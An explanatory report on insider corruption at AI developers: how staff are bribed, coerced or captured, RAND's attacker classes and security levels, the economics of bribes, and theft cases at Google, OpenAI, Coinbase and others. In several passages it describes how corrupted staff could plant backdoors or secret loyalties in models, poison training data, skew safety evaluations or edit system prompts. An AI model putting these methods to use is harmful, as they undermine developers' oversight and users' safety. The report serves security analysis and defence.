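# Insider corruption at AI developers: how bribed or captured staff can compromise AI systems

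## What insider corruption is and what an AI developer has to protect

Insider corruption at an AI developer occurs when someone who works for the company or one of its suppliers misuses a trusted position on behalf of a party that has paid, pressured or won over that person. The result may be a theft, a hidden change to a model, or an approval that the person should have refused. The subject has drawn attention because a few companies now build AI models that rivals and foreign governments want, and ordinary employees handle those models every day. Nobody has publicly confirmed a case in which a bribed employee altered or released a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time), so much of the evidence on the danger comes from thefts, from bribery in other industries and from the judgement of security experts.

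### Who counts as an insider, and as a corrupted one

In *Defining Insider Threats*, the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, broadly defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. Its examples include product developers, contractors, vendors, custodians and repair staff. For an AI developer, the definition should also include access to decisions, because a person who votes on whether to release a model is worth corrupting even if they have no access to its servers. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) also applies the term to AI models, but this report uses it only for people.

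People come to serve an outside party in different ways. Bribery means giving or promising something of value (cash, shares, a job, a favour to a relative) so that a person misuses a position of trust. Coercion uses a threat instead of a reward, such as exposing a secret or harming family abroad. An outside party can also select someone before the company hires them, in which case the intrusion happens at hiring and the outside party doesn't need to approach an existing employee.

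Captured staff are harder to identify. Their judgement has come to serve an interested party, with or without an explicit bribe, and they may sincerely believe that it has not. For example, a safety tester who hopes for a senior job at the customer most eager to get the model might, over some months, become more lenient about borderline results. No one has offered the tester anything, and a prosecutor would struggle to find a single corrupt act. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, lists bribes, extortion and candidate placement among 38 attack methods, but has no separate entry for capture.

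Insider corruption can fall under several existing categories of insider threat. CISA has a class of "collusive threats", in which insiders work with an outside attacker, and separately lists corruption beside espionage and sabotage. INSA, an American association for the intelligence and national security field, defines insider sabotage as the destruction of property with intent to harm the organisation or someone in it, and insider fraud as the modification or misuse of its information, data or systems for personal gain. Suppose an engineer takes money to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present. This fits INSA's definition of fraud better than its definition of sabotage, because the model would still work and the engineer might not intend to harm the company.

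### Carelessness, job-changers and whistleblowers

A company may lose as much when an employee describes an unpublished training method at a party as when the employee sells it, but the two cases need different remedies. *Malicious Insider Threats*, an academic overview, suggests better training or procedures to prevent honest mistakes and better engagement with workers to prevent negligence. These measures would do little to stop an employee who knowingly breaks the rules for money.

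Taking files to a new job is closer to insider corruption. CISA mentions insiders who stole proprietary data in the mistaken hope of advancing their careers. That is deliberate theft, but no outside party bribed them. If the new employer asked for the files, however, the arrangement starts to look like a bribe, with the job as the thing of value.

A pending criminal case shows how hard it can be to tell these apart from outside. On 30 September 2026, a team sweeping for surveillance equipment at OpenAI found a hidden recorder in a conference room, according to Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026). The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer on the product team, nine days later. Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that prosecutors claimed a member of the Saudi royal family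 had been working to recruit him for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. Such an approach might be ordinary recruitment, an inducement, or both.

Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to the eavesdropping charge and denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia. His lawyer argued that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or worked as an unregistered foreign agent. Prosecutors replied that the lawyer was wrong to presume their investigation was complete. On 24 November, a magistrate judge ruled that Alfozan could leave jail on a $1 million bond, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting. The published accounts contain no allegation of bribery.

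In an access log, whistleblowing can look the same as corruption, because in both cases a trusted person passes confidential material to someone outside. The two differ in content, recipient and reward. A whistleblower discloses evidence of danger or wrongdoing to a regulator, a board or the public, while a corrupted insider gives something useful to a party that wants the exchange kept secret.

Companies and their staff will sometimes disagree about whether a disclosure is legitimate. OpenAI recently dismissed three researchers after an internal investigation into alleged breaches of its policies on sensitive information, according to *FBI Arrests Former OpenAI Engineer Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device*, a report from The AZB, a minor outlet. The researchers publicly dispute the circumstances and have raised concerns about employees' freedom to discuss AI safety.

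### What a thief would want

Model weights are the learned numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense. To run the model, the thief needs only computing power, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words), and the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, so a company has some chance of noticing when someone takes a copy.

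Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. It gives the example of the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which could have leaked through one overheard phone call. The study also cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A buyer needs chips, data and engineers to exploit an insight, but with those can apply a good technique to every later generation of models, whereas stolen weights provide a single model that becomes outdated.

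The allegations against Alfozan concern this softer kind of asset. Prosecutors say they found dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings or conversations, many touching on possible trade secrets, and a photograph of a confidential term sheet for a partnership (The Straits Times, *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*, 2026). OpenAI said in October that it had no indication of improper access to weights, source code or customer data. If both statements are right, an insider could collect commercially sensitive material without improperly accessing the files the company guards most closely.

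An AI developer has to protect its secrets, ensure that its model behaves as intended, and ensure that the people who evaluate the model do so honestly.

### From data collection to release

RAND listed five environments in which a model needs protection: training, research on trained models, internal use, public access through an API (the interface by which customers' software calls the model), and installation on another organisation's machines. The list covers only places where the model's weights are present, so it leaves out meetings where staff make some of the decisions that lead to a release. RAND also studied only theft. What an insider could alter or approve at each step is therefore inferred from how developers build models, and no confirmed case of a bribed insider supports the inference.

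AI development begins with data, which developers often scrape from public sources or buy from commercial aggregators. The recipe for filtering and mixing the data, which data engineers know, is worth stealing, though the raw text hardly is. Contractors who write and rank example answers could slant their ratings for a bribe, a data engineer could slip in poisoned documents, and a purchasing manager could accept a tainted dataset for a kickback.

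Researchers, the engineers who run the computing clusters and data centre technicians all work close to the weights that training produces, although RAND pointed out that most uses do not require unrestricted read access to all of them. Many more people need to know the architecture, which an engineer can memorise and take elsewhere. A corrupted researcher could also change the training code to give the model a secret loyalty, meaning hidden behaviour that makes it serve a particular person or group without its users or developer knowing. A second corrupted employee, an engineer, could approve the change in code review.

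Testers, some from outside the company, then probe the model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. They may work with a version whose safeguards are off, and they learn which attacks succeed, so other people would pay for what they know. A tester could also distort the results by dropping the worst runs, choosing questions unlikely to expose problems, or passing the test set to the training team so that the model scores well on it, and then certify that the model stayed below a danger threshold.

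The next stage is the release gate, where named people must approve a model before it moves closer to use. Technical access matters little here. Executives and safety leads, perhaps with a board committee, read a summary and decide, so whoever drafts the summary may have as much influence as those who sign it. An insider could steal little beyond launch plans and test reports, but a corrupt approver could pass a model with a known defect, and the record would look normal because approving models is that person's job.

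Deployment adds more insiders. Operations engineers can reach the machines that run the model, and so perhaps the weights. Support staff may be able to read customers' conversations. An engineer with the right permissions could loosen a filter or edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. Account managers help decide which customers get restricted features, and someone might pay to influence that decision. If a customer runs the model on its own premises, the customer's administrators are effectively insiders too.

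A robot gives bribers more people to target than software alone does. Its firmware, the low-level software inside motors, sensors and batteries, depends on embedded-software engineers and on whoever holds the signing key, the secret that marks an update as genuine. A corrupt engineer with that key could send a malicious update to every robot in use. Purchasing staff and suppliers could sell the designs, or let through a counterfeit brake or a radio module with a hidden channel. An inspector at the body that certifies safety could pass a robot that does not stop when it should, though a dishonest company engineer might get the same result by sending the laboratory an unrepresentative unit. Compromised hardware also takes longer to fix than a hosted chatbot, which the developer can switch off centrally, because a faulty brake has to be removed from each robot by hand.

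### Attacker classes and security levels

A developer needs to know roughly what kind of attacker it faces to judge how much protection is enough. RAND sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the class with the same number. The budget listed for each class is the maximum for a single operation.

| Attacker class | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers | Matching defence |
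|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
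| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

Systems at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart their attackers, or most of them. The claim is weaker for SL5, which describes a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

RAND groups insiders with ten-person hacking teams that have a million dollars, because a robust defence against either takes a comparable level of investment, even though the measures overlap only in part. A single employee would rank near the bottom of the table by money and staff, but may start with a great deal of access to the organisation, while the outside attackers in OC1, OC2 and OC3 all start with none. RAND's example of such an insider is a senior member of the research team.

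SL2 leaves insiders out for the same reason. It is meant to stop OC2 attackers, who by definition start outside. RAND explicitly excludes insiders from the threat model at this level and calls them one of the biggest risks to a system secured to it. A company could adopt every SL2 measure, from hardware security keys to encrypted storage, and still lose its weights to a bribed engineer, because the engineer's key and password are genuine.

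SL3 covers insiders, but mainly those who act with modest means. RAND's classes are cumulative, so an intelligence agency in OC4 can do everything an OC3 attacker can and also has a hundred specialists. An engineer who sells files alone falls under OC3, but one who gets tools and instructions from a foreign service is part of an OC4 or OC5 operation, which SL3 was not meant to stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues address planted operatives at the fourth of their own matching levels for insights, and concede that such people remain difficult to detect even there.

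All of this rests on expert opinion. RAND interviewed 32 people for the 2024 study, and only two of them specialized in insider threats, although the experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. The scale also measures protection against theft. RAND's later design study, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, extends SL5 to the integrity of weights, so that nobody can secretly change them on the machines that run the model. The 2024 levels do not address how hard it would be to bribe someone who votes on a model's release, and a developer could reach SL3 for its weights while one person still controlled that decision.

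## How staff are recruited and what a bribe has to outweigh

If one person can copy a model's weights or decide whether to release it, outsiders have good reason to win that person over. Intelligence services have long recruited insiders in stages, typically by finding someone with access, learning what that person needs, building a relationship and then asking for something. Criminals often skip most of these steps and simply offer money.

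### From first contact to request

Recruiters care about access more than seniority. According to RAND, such operations often begin with a search for people who have access and are also vulnerable or influential. At an AI developer, this could be a researcher who can read the weights, a contractor who sees customers' conversations, or a cleaner who sees the whiteboards.

The first contact usually looks ordinary. A recruiter may pose as a business partner or an academic with an attractive proposal, and may meet people at conferences, online, or wherever the target group spends its free time. AI researchers are fairly easy to approach this way because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, the field is small, its culture values openness, and anyone can find a plausible reason to ask a technical question. A stranger who asks detailed questions about a training run at a poster session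 is far more likely to be a graduate student than a spy.

Over the following weeks or months, the recruiter learns about the person's debts, grievances, beliefs and family. An experienced recruiter would rather find someone who has already half decided to act and is waiting for an opportunity than persuade someone who is content. The recruiter may eventually offer something other than cash, and may offer it to someone other than the employee. In the Alfozan case, prosecutors allege that a Saudi military official bought the business-class tickets on which the engineer's wife and infant son left the United States, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). The published accounts do not call the tickets a bribe.

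The first request may be small. RAND describes recruiters who persuade someone to do a minor favour, such as copying one file, and insist that it is trivial. Later they tell the person that it was a serious and perhaps criminal act, and threaten to report them unless the favours continue. An employee can end up granting a request that they would have refused if it had come first. The best time to own up is therefore right after the first favour, when the employee has done the least harm and the recruiter has the least to threaten them with.

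RAND stresses that a recruiter never has to reveal who wants the information. The recruiter can claim to work for anyone and can choose a story that suits the employee's views. They might pose as a transparency campaigner to an employee who thinks the company is too secretive, or describe a scheme to slow AI down to one who thinks it is advancing too fast. Some people who take bribes believe that someone is paying them to try out a new product. Loyalty to the company is therefore a weaker defence than it sounds, since a loyal employee may not know that there is anything to refuse.

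Some approaches to staff never include a request. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe elicitation, in which someone steers a friendly conversation so that the other person gives away secrets without noticing. An employee who falls for it has been careless or unlucky rather than corrupt, but a recruiter can use the same conversations to find out who might later take money.

### How feasible experts think each approach is

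RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* scores each approach from 1 to 5 on how likely a single operation is to succeed. A 1 means a chance of up to 20%, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80%. The experts gave every human approach a 1 for the two weakest classes of attacker, OC1 and OC2, so the table starts with OC3, which includes criminal syndicates.

| Approach | What the outside party does | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
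|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes and cooperation | Pays or persuades someone who has access | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | Threatens the person, their family or their reputation | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Candidate placement | Trains an agent who then applies for a job | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Organisational leverage | Gains a hold over the company through investment, grants or contracts | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Organisationally approved access | Gets the company's leaders to grant access, often secretly | 2 | 3 | 5 |

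The experts gave a well-funded criminal group (OC3) a 60 to 80% chance of succeeding with bribery, the same chance they gave a typical operation by a leading intelligence agency with ten times the budget. Few of the study's 38 attack methods scored higher for OC3.

The experts assumed an average technology company with only basic security, whereas a frontier developer should be harder to penetrate. They counted an attack as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remained. Each score is for the most capable attacker in its class. The experts' opinions on human intelligence operations varied widely, and most commented on fewer than half of the methods. The scores are therefore best read as a ranking. By that ranking, bribery and threats are within reach of criminals, while the slower methods are mostly limited to states.

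Candidate placement is slow because preparing an agent takes years, but the state can choose its target later. Many organisations select staff by similar criteria, so an agent with a good degree and a clean record can apply to whichever company becomes of interest. RAND's examples come from older institutions. One is Marcus Klingberg, who was deputy head of Israel's biological research institute and passed secrets to the Soviet Union.

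Organisational leverage does not require a corrupt employee. An investor might promote a partnership with another institution that includes legitimate access to the company's systems, and everyone who signs the contract could be acting honestly. Most internal controls are of little use in this case, because the company's leaders know about the access and the people who run the controls have agreed to it.

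Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add seduction, which the 2024 study does not score, to the list. They warn that foreign intelligence agents have sought long romantic relationships to get information and lasting access to people who have it. They also add former employees, whom experts thought even amateurs could exploit. Twenty experts took part in their 2025 workshop, and those present repeatedly named human intelligence gathering as their highest priority, although much of their worry was about careless talk rather than corruption.

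### Who agrees, and why

The most influential account of how an employee turns into a danger comes from two researchers who worked backwards from known cases. Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, a 2015 article in the CIA's journal, describe a path with four elements that tend to build up in roughly this order:

1. Personal predispositions, such as an addiction, trouble getting on with others, a history of breaking rules, or ties to people with hostile interests.
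2. Stressors, which may be personal, professional or financial.
3. Concerning behaviour that others can see, such as security violations, unreported travel or quarrels with colleagues.
4. A poor response by the organisation, which may ignore the behaviour or react so harshly that it makes matters worse.

Thomas Dolce, a civilian employee of the US Army, committed most of his espionage during the three years when his wife was dying of cancer, soon after his mother's sudden death. Financial stress helped lead several other well-known spies into espionage, including the CIA officers Aldrich Ames and Harold Nicholson. Shaw and Sellers illustrate the fourth element with a chief information officer whose company dismissed him for spying on executives' messages. He hacked the company several years later and said afterwards that his motive was the humiliating way security staff had treated him.

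In a 2010 study that Shaw and Sellers cite, 78% of insiders had at least one bad experience at work, such as a poor review, before they contacted a foreign government, and 92% had one before they handed over secrets. Another 2010 study found that 20 of 24 convicted American spies had difficulties with alcohol. Research on insider attacks against computer systems in the financial sector found that in 31% of cases other people, most often colleagues, had specific knowledge of the insider's plans.

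Such figures describe people already known to have offended, so they are of little use in predicting who will offend next. Suppose one of a company's 4,000 employees is a spy. If half of all employees have a bad experience at work in a given year, that warning sign applies to about 2,000 people, probably including the spy. Shaw and Sellers acknowledge that few people with these characteristics ever do anything wrong, and that good management can stop someone from moving closer to an offence. The model is better suited to finding employees who need help than to identifying suspects.

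The critical pathway model also fits some kinds of insider better than others. Shaw and Sellers write that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts". That seems too strong, since it does not fit RAND's account of employees who help a false campaigner or a false customer, and captured staff may have no addiction, grievance or record of misconduct. Shaw later included "crime scripts", the typical steps by which insiders carry out their plans, in *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security*. These may be more useful against a bribed employee with an unremarkable life, because they concern the person's actions rather than their character or history.

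*Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), by Katherine Herbig of PERSEREC, a US defence centre that studies personnel security, looks at motives more directly. It covers 173 Americans who spied between 1947 and 2007. Money was a leading motive for much of the Cold War, but after 1990 the most common motive became divided loyalties, meaning an attachment to another country or cause. About 80% of the spies who began after 1990 received no payment, and two-thirds volunteered.

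An account that begins with a recruiter doesn't fit the volunteers. Nobody had to find or befriend them, so training staff to spot suspicious strangers would not have caught them. The figures on payment are less clear than they look, however, because the authorities may have caught some spies before they were paid. People with access to state secrets may also differ from staff at a technology company. Motives are hard to establish because they are often mixed and spies have reasons to lie about them. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, said he did it purely for money, but people who knew him thought he had other motives too.

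### Four bribery cases at technology companies

The following cases come from a carmaker, a cryptocurrency exchange, a social network and a telephone company. They are evidence of how bribery of technology staff works, but they apply to AI developers only by analogy, because none involved a frontier model.

In the summer of 2020, Egor Kriuchkov, a Russian visitor, tried to recruit an employee at Tesla's factory in Nevada. According to US prosecutors, he took the employee and some friends on a trip to Lake Tahoe, paid for everything, and eventually offered the employee $1 million to put malicious software on the company's network. His associates planned to steal data and demand a ransom. The employee told Tesla, which told the FBI, and agents arrested Kriuchkov that August. He pleaded guilty in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to the time he had already spent in jail.

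In May 2025 Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed that criminals had paid customer-support workers outside the United States to copy the records of almost 70,000 customers. The criminals wanted to impersonate Coinbase and trick those customers into handing over their money. They also demanded $20 million from the company to keep quiet. Coinbase refused, dismissed the workers, and offered the same sum as a reward for information about the attackers. It estimated that the breach would cost between $180 million and $400 million. A civil lawsuit alleges that one worker at an Indian contractor received $200 for each photograph of her screen. In December 2025, Coinbase's chief executive announced that police in Hyderabad had arrested a former support agent.

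Ahmad Abouammo worked on media partnerships at Twitter and passed private information about critics of the Saudi government to Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors at his trial said he was paid hundreds of thousands of dollars for it, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint. A jury convicted him in 2022, and the judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison. He appealed, so that sentence may not be final. His case comes closest to what an AI developer might fear from a state, because the buyer was a government and the employee used access that came with his job.

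From 2012, Muhammad Fahd, a Pakistani citizen, bribed AT&T staff at a call centre in Washington State to unlock phones so that customers could leave the company's network. He contacted the staff through Facebook under a false name. When AT&T changed its systems, he paid staff to install malicious software that let him unlock phones from abroad. Prosecutors said that he paid more than $1 million in bribes, including $428,500 to one employee, and that AT&T lost over $200 million. A judge sentenced Fahd to 12 years in prison in 2021.

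The bribes were small compared with the damage. AT&T lost about $200 for every dollar paid in bribes. The cases range from an approach that failed within weeks to a scheme that ran for about five years. The sample is biased towards approaches that employees reported and schemes that investigators uncovered, because undetected bribes don't become public.

### What AI companies tell their staff

OpenAI has warned staff in training sessions that competitors and agents of foreign states might offer them money, listen to them in cafés or try to seduce them, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal for an article in Mint. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings.

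In one of OpenAI's scenarios, a spy regularly brings a child to a playground in San Francisco, befriends an employee who is there with their own child, and asks about work during small talk. In another story, a foreign intelligence service sent a blonde woman with champagne to a US diplomat's hotel room in Russia, then a red-haired woman, and then a young man. The playground scenario is more instructive because nothing about it would seem odd until the questions accumulated.

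Staff should not wear the company's logo outside the office, because it makes people with access easier to find, which is the first step in recruiting them. They should also use privacy screens on public transport, and wipe whiteboards in case someone has recruited the kitchen or cleaning staff.

These warnings show what the companies worry about, but they are weak evidence of how often anyone tries to recruit their staff. The security experts who comment in the same article think the threat is large. One said that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there", but he runs a firm that sells security assessments and offered no data. In the Alfozan case, the criminal complaint did not explain what the engineer might have wanted to do with the recordings, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

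### The arithmetic of a bribe

Economists treat corruption as a gamble. A purely self-interested person accepts a bribe B when

B > p(F + L) + m

Here p is the probability of getting caught, F is the penalty in money (including the cost of any prison time), and L is the future income the person would lose. The gain from the bribe is certain, but the person loses F and L only if caught. The last term, m, is the moral cost, the sum that would just compensate the person for doing something they believe is wrong.

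The bribe needed to get an engineer to copy or alter a model depends on what the engineer stands to lose, not on what the model is worth or cost to train. This explains how bribes of about $1 million could cause $200 million of damage at AT&T.

An engineer at a frontier developer might earn a salary of $385,000 and have $2.2 million in shares still to come. These figures are assumed but realistic. Shibu (2025), in *This New AI Startup Led By a Former OpenAI Exec*, reported average salaries of $292,115 for 29 technical employees at OpenAI and $387,500 for 14 at Anthropic, based on visa filings that leave out shares and bonuses. If a conviction would cost the engineer five years of salary and all of the shares, L is 5 × $385,000 + $2.2 million, or $4.125 million. If the chance of detection is 0.3, the penalty is equivalent to $1 million, and the engineer has no scruples (m = 0), the smallest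 tempting bribe is 0.3 × ($1 million + $4.125 million), or about $1.5 million.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions, and no one has measured any of them for AI staff. The following table shows how the result changes when one assumption is varied at a time.

| Assumption | Smallest tempting bribe |
|---|---|
| As above | $1.54 million |
| Chance of detection is 0.1 | $0.51 million |
| Chance of detection is 0.6 | $3.08 million |
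| The engineer already owns the shares and would keep them | $0.88 million |
| The authorities confiscate the bribe if they catch the engineer | $2.20 million |
| The engineer would lose $1.5 million in shares every year for five years | $3.13 million |

The last row uses OpenAI's average stock-based pay per employee in 2025, from *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Major Tech Startup in History*, another Wall Street Journal article, published in Hindustan Times. Large awards to a few top researchers push up that average, so a typical engineer probably has less to lose.

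By RAND's estimates, an OC3 group has at most $1 million for a whole operation, which would not cover the bribe in the main example. The bribe would use about 15% of the budget of an OC4 operation, which has up to $10 million, and RAND estimated that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 such operations a year. It would use only about 0.15% of an OC5 operation's $1 billion. On these assumptions, even very high staff pay would price out criminals but not intelligence agencies, which could still afford the bribes with little difficulty.

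This seems to clash with the experts' view that OC3 groups have a 60 to 80% chance of success with bribery, but the two can be reconciled in several ways. The experts had an average technology company in mind, where staff earn less and detection is less likely. A recruiter can also target an engineer who is easier to bribe than most, such as one who is in debt, is angry, or thinks the risk of detection is small. And because the decision depends on what the employee believes about the risk, someone who thinks a payment is an honest consulting fee will expect no penalty, see nothing wrong with taking it, and accept almost any sum.

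Under extortion, B is the harm that the person avoids by giving in, and a violent state can make that harm outweigh any salary. Someone who has already taken one bribe is in a similar position. They can be punished for the first offence whether or not they commit a second, and the recruiter can raise p to nearly 1 by informing on them. The recruiter may therefore pay much less for later favours than for the first.

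### Contractors with little to lose

The same condition gives a much smaller bribe for a contractor who earns $10,000 a year in a country where the developer's home authorities cannot prosecute, so that the penalty F is zero. If dismissal would mean six months without work, L is $5,000, and with a 0.3 chance of detection the smallest tempting bribe is $1,500. That is about a thousandth of the bribe needed to tempt the engineer. Even if dismissal meant five years without work, the figure would rise only to $15,000.

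An individual hacker with RAND's OC2 budget of $10,000 could afford a bribe of $1,500, although the experts gave such attackers almost no chance of succeeding with one. RAND was asking who could get closer to a model's weights, which support workers and data raters normally can't access. That probably explains the low scores, which are therefore no reason to discount the other kinds of harm such workers could do.

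The Coinbase case resembles this example. To a worker on $10,000 a year, the alleged $200 for a single photograph would be about a week's wages. The arrest in Hyderabad shows that "beyond the reach of prosecution" can be wrong, since local police may act even when American police cannot. But such an arrest won't deter a contractor who has never heard of it.

### Whether higher pay reduces corruption

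If L deters bribery, an employer can try to keep staff honest by raising L. Gary Becker and George Stigler made this argument about police officers and inspectors in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974). An official who earns the market wage loses little on dismissal, because a similar job is available elsewhere. Paying more than the market wage gives the official something to lose every year. Becker and Stigler also suggested that officials could post a bond when they start, which they would forfeit for misconduct and otherwise get back on retirement.

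The necessary premium can be large. With no legal penalty and no moral cost, pay deters a bribe only when the employee's loss if caught (L) exceeds the bribe (B) divided by the probability of detection (p). If that probability is 0.3, deterring a $1 million bribe requires a loss of more than $3.3 million. If it is 0.1, the loss must exceed $10 million, so high pay does little to deter bribery at a company that rarely detects it.

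Shares that an employee receives only after some years of service work much like Becker and Stigler's bond. AI companies grant a lot of stock, but they do it to keep staff from leaving, and competition for talent can weaken the bond. The Hindustan Times article mentions that OpenAI dropped a rule that staff had to stay six months before owning any of their shares. New employees can now own some shares sooner, so they would lose less if the company dismissed them.

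Becker and Stigler's argument depends on how much more this job pays than the next one, and an engineer at one AI developer can often earn as much at another. If the company dismisses a corrupt engineer quietly to avoid embarrassment, the engineer may be back at work within weeks, and L will then be small however high the salary. The $4.125 million in the worked example applies only if the offence becomes known and ends the engineer's career for at least five years.

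Evidence on penalties is more encouraging than evidence on pay. *An Experimental Bribery Game* (Klaus Abbink, Bernd Irlenbusch and Elke Renner, 2002) describes a laboratory test in which one participant played a firm and could send money to another, who played an official and could then favour the firm. The same pairs met for 30 rounds, and many built up a steady exchange of bribes and favours although nobody could enforce a deal. Bribery did not noticeably change when the favours also cost the other people in the room money. In a further version, each accepted bribe carried a 0.3% chance that both players would lose everything they had earned, and bribery fell significantly.

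A pair that exchanged a bribe in all 30 rounds would have faced a total risk of about 9%, and participants tended to underestimate it. The experiment supports the part of the condition in which a small chance of a large loss matters. It gives less support to the hope that staff will refuse bribes because strangers would suffer. However, participants played for modest sums in a laboratory, and the experiment did not vary the official's salary, so the results do not directly test the case for high pay.

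Ghana came closer to a direct test in 2010, when its government doubled police salaries, partly to reduce corruption on the roads. In *Do Higher Salaries Lower Petty Corruption?* (2015), Jeremy Foltz and Kweku Opoku-Agyemang compared Ghana's police with officials whose pay had not doubled, using records from more than 2,100 long-distance truck journeys with over 45,000 opportunities for a bribe. After the pay rise, the police tried harder to collect bribes, and drivers paid them more in total.

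This is evidence against the idea that high pay alone prevents corruption, but it does not refute Becker and Stigler, whose argument requires a real risk of dismissal. If officers almost never lose their jobs for taking bribes, p is close to zero and doubling their salary adds almost nothing to the expected loss. Officers at a roadblock were also demanding small sums from drivers many times a day, whereas an AI engineer might receive one large offer in a career. Even so, higher pay at AI developers may do nothing to deter bribery if bribe-taking is not detected.

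High pay also does not address many motives. Ana Montes, an American intelligence analyst, spied for Cuba for well over a decade because she opposed US policy in Central America, and a bigger salary would not have changed her mind. High pay does not remove a threat to someone's family, stop an employee from resenting being passed over, or protect a lonely one from a charming stranger. Well-paid employees can still be under financial stress if they gamble or have borrowed against shares that later fall in value.

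In the AI industry, high pay may even help to disguise a bribe. In 2025 Meta offered some researchers and executives at rival companies packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. These were job offers, and nobody has suggested otherwise. But where such sums are normal, a generous offer from a customer or a foreign fund does not look suspicious, and the person who receives it may still make decisions for their current employer for months before leaving.

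## Theft of models, code and research by insiders

An employee can steal a model's weights or the knowledge used to make it. The weights are in effect one very large file, so a company can keep them on a few guarded servers. Algorithmic insights are spread across source code, design documents, messages and people's memories, and an employee can pass them on in conversation. The best-known court cases against staff at AI and robotics companies concern this kind of knowledge, and none has established that an insider stole a frontier model's weights.

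### Why insights are harder to lock away

How easily someone can steal an insight depends on its size, how many people need it for their work, where it exists, and whether outsiders can infer it from the finished product. A new prompt format takes a sentence or two to describe, while a custom training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, the same training recipe can exist as code, as internal documentation and as knowledge in its developers' heads. A thief who can't copy the code may photograph the documentation or get a developer to describe the recipe in conversation.

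The researchers listed 44 ways of obtaining insights, in nine categories. Most came from RAND's earlier study of model weights. The six new ones are exploiting former employees, drawing out secrets in conversation, surveillance from outside the premises, surveillance inside them, reading over someone's shoulder, and poisoning training data so that a model later reveals insights. Only the last requires much knowledge of AI.

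The study's twenty experts thought several methods were feasible even for the amateurs in RAND's lowest class of attacker, OC1. These included exploiting exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and former employees, tricking staff, and tampering with software components. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute this mainly to human and procedural failures at the company, since none of these methods requires much technical skill. For example, an engineer who leaves on bad terms can easily get back in if the old account still works a month later.

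The scores measure agreement among the experts more than the likelihood of success. Each expert gave a yes-or-no answer about each method, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A high score means most experts thought the method was feasible. RAND's 2024 scores for weights, by contrast, were estimates of the chance of success.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres. His job gave him authorised access to confidential material about the data centres' chips, the machines that house them, and the software that coordinates thousands of chips to train large models.

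According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began copying text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop in May 2022. He then converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his personal cloud account. Google had a system that monitored and logged certain transfers, but he uploaded more than 1,000 files over almost a year.

Google first detected an upload by Ding in December 2023, when he copied more files to a second account while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Three weeks later, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up. It then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, which had begun 19 months before. Security footage also showed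 a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on days when Ding was abroad.

According to the indictment, Ding received emails less than a month after the uploads began from the chief executive of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, who had offered him the post of chief technology officer. The salary was 100,000 yuan a month, or about $178,000 a year, plus a bonus and shares. Ding later founded a company, Zhisuan, and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

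Prosecutors did not allege that Rongshu asked or paid for Google's files. Because the uploads began before the emails, Ding may have been collecting material to make himself more valuable to his next employer. He may equally have been in talks with Rongshu already.

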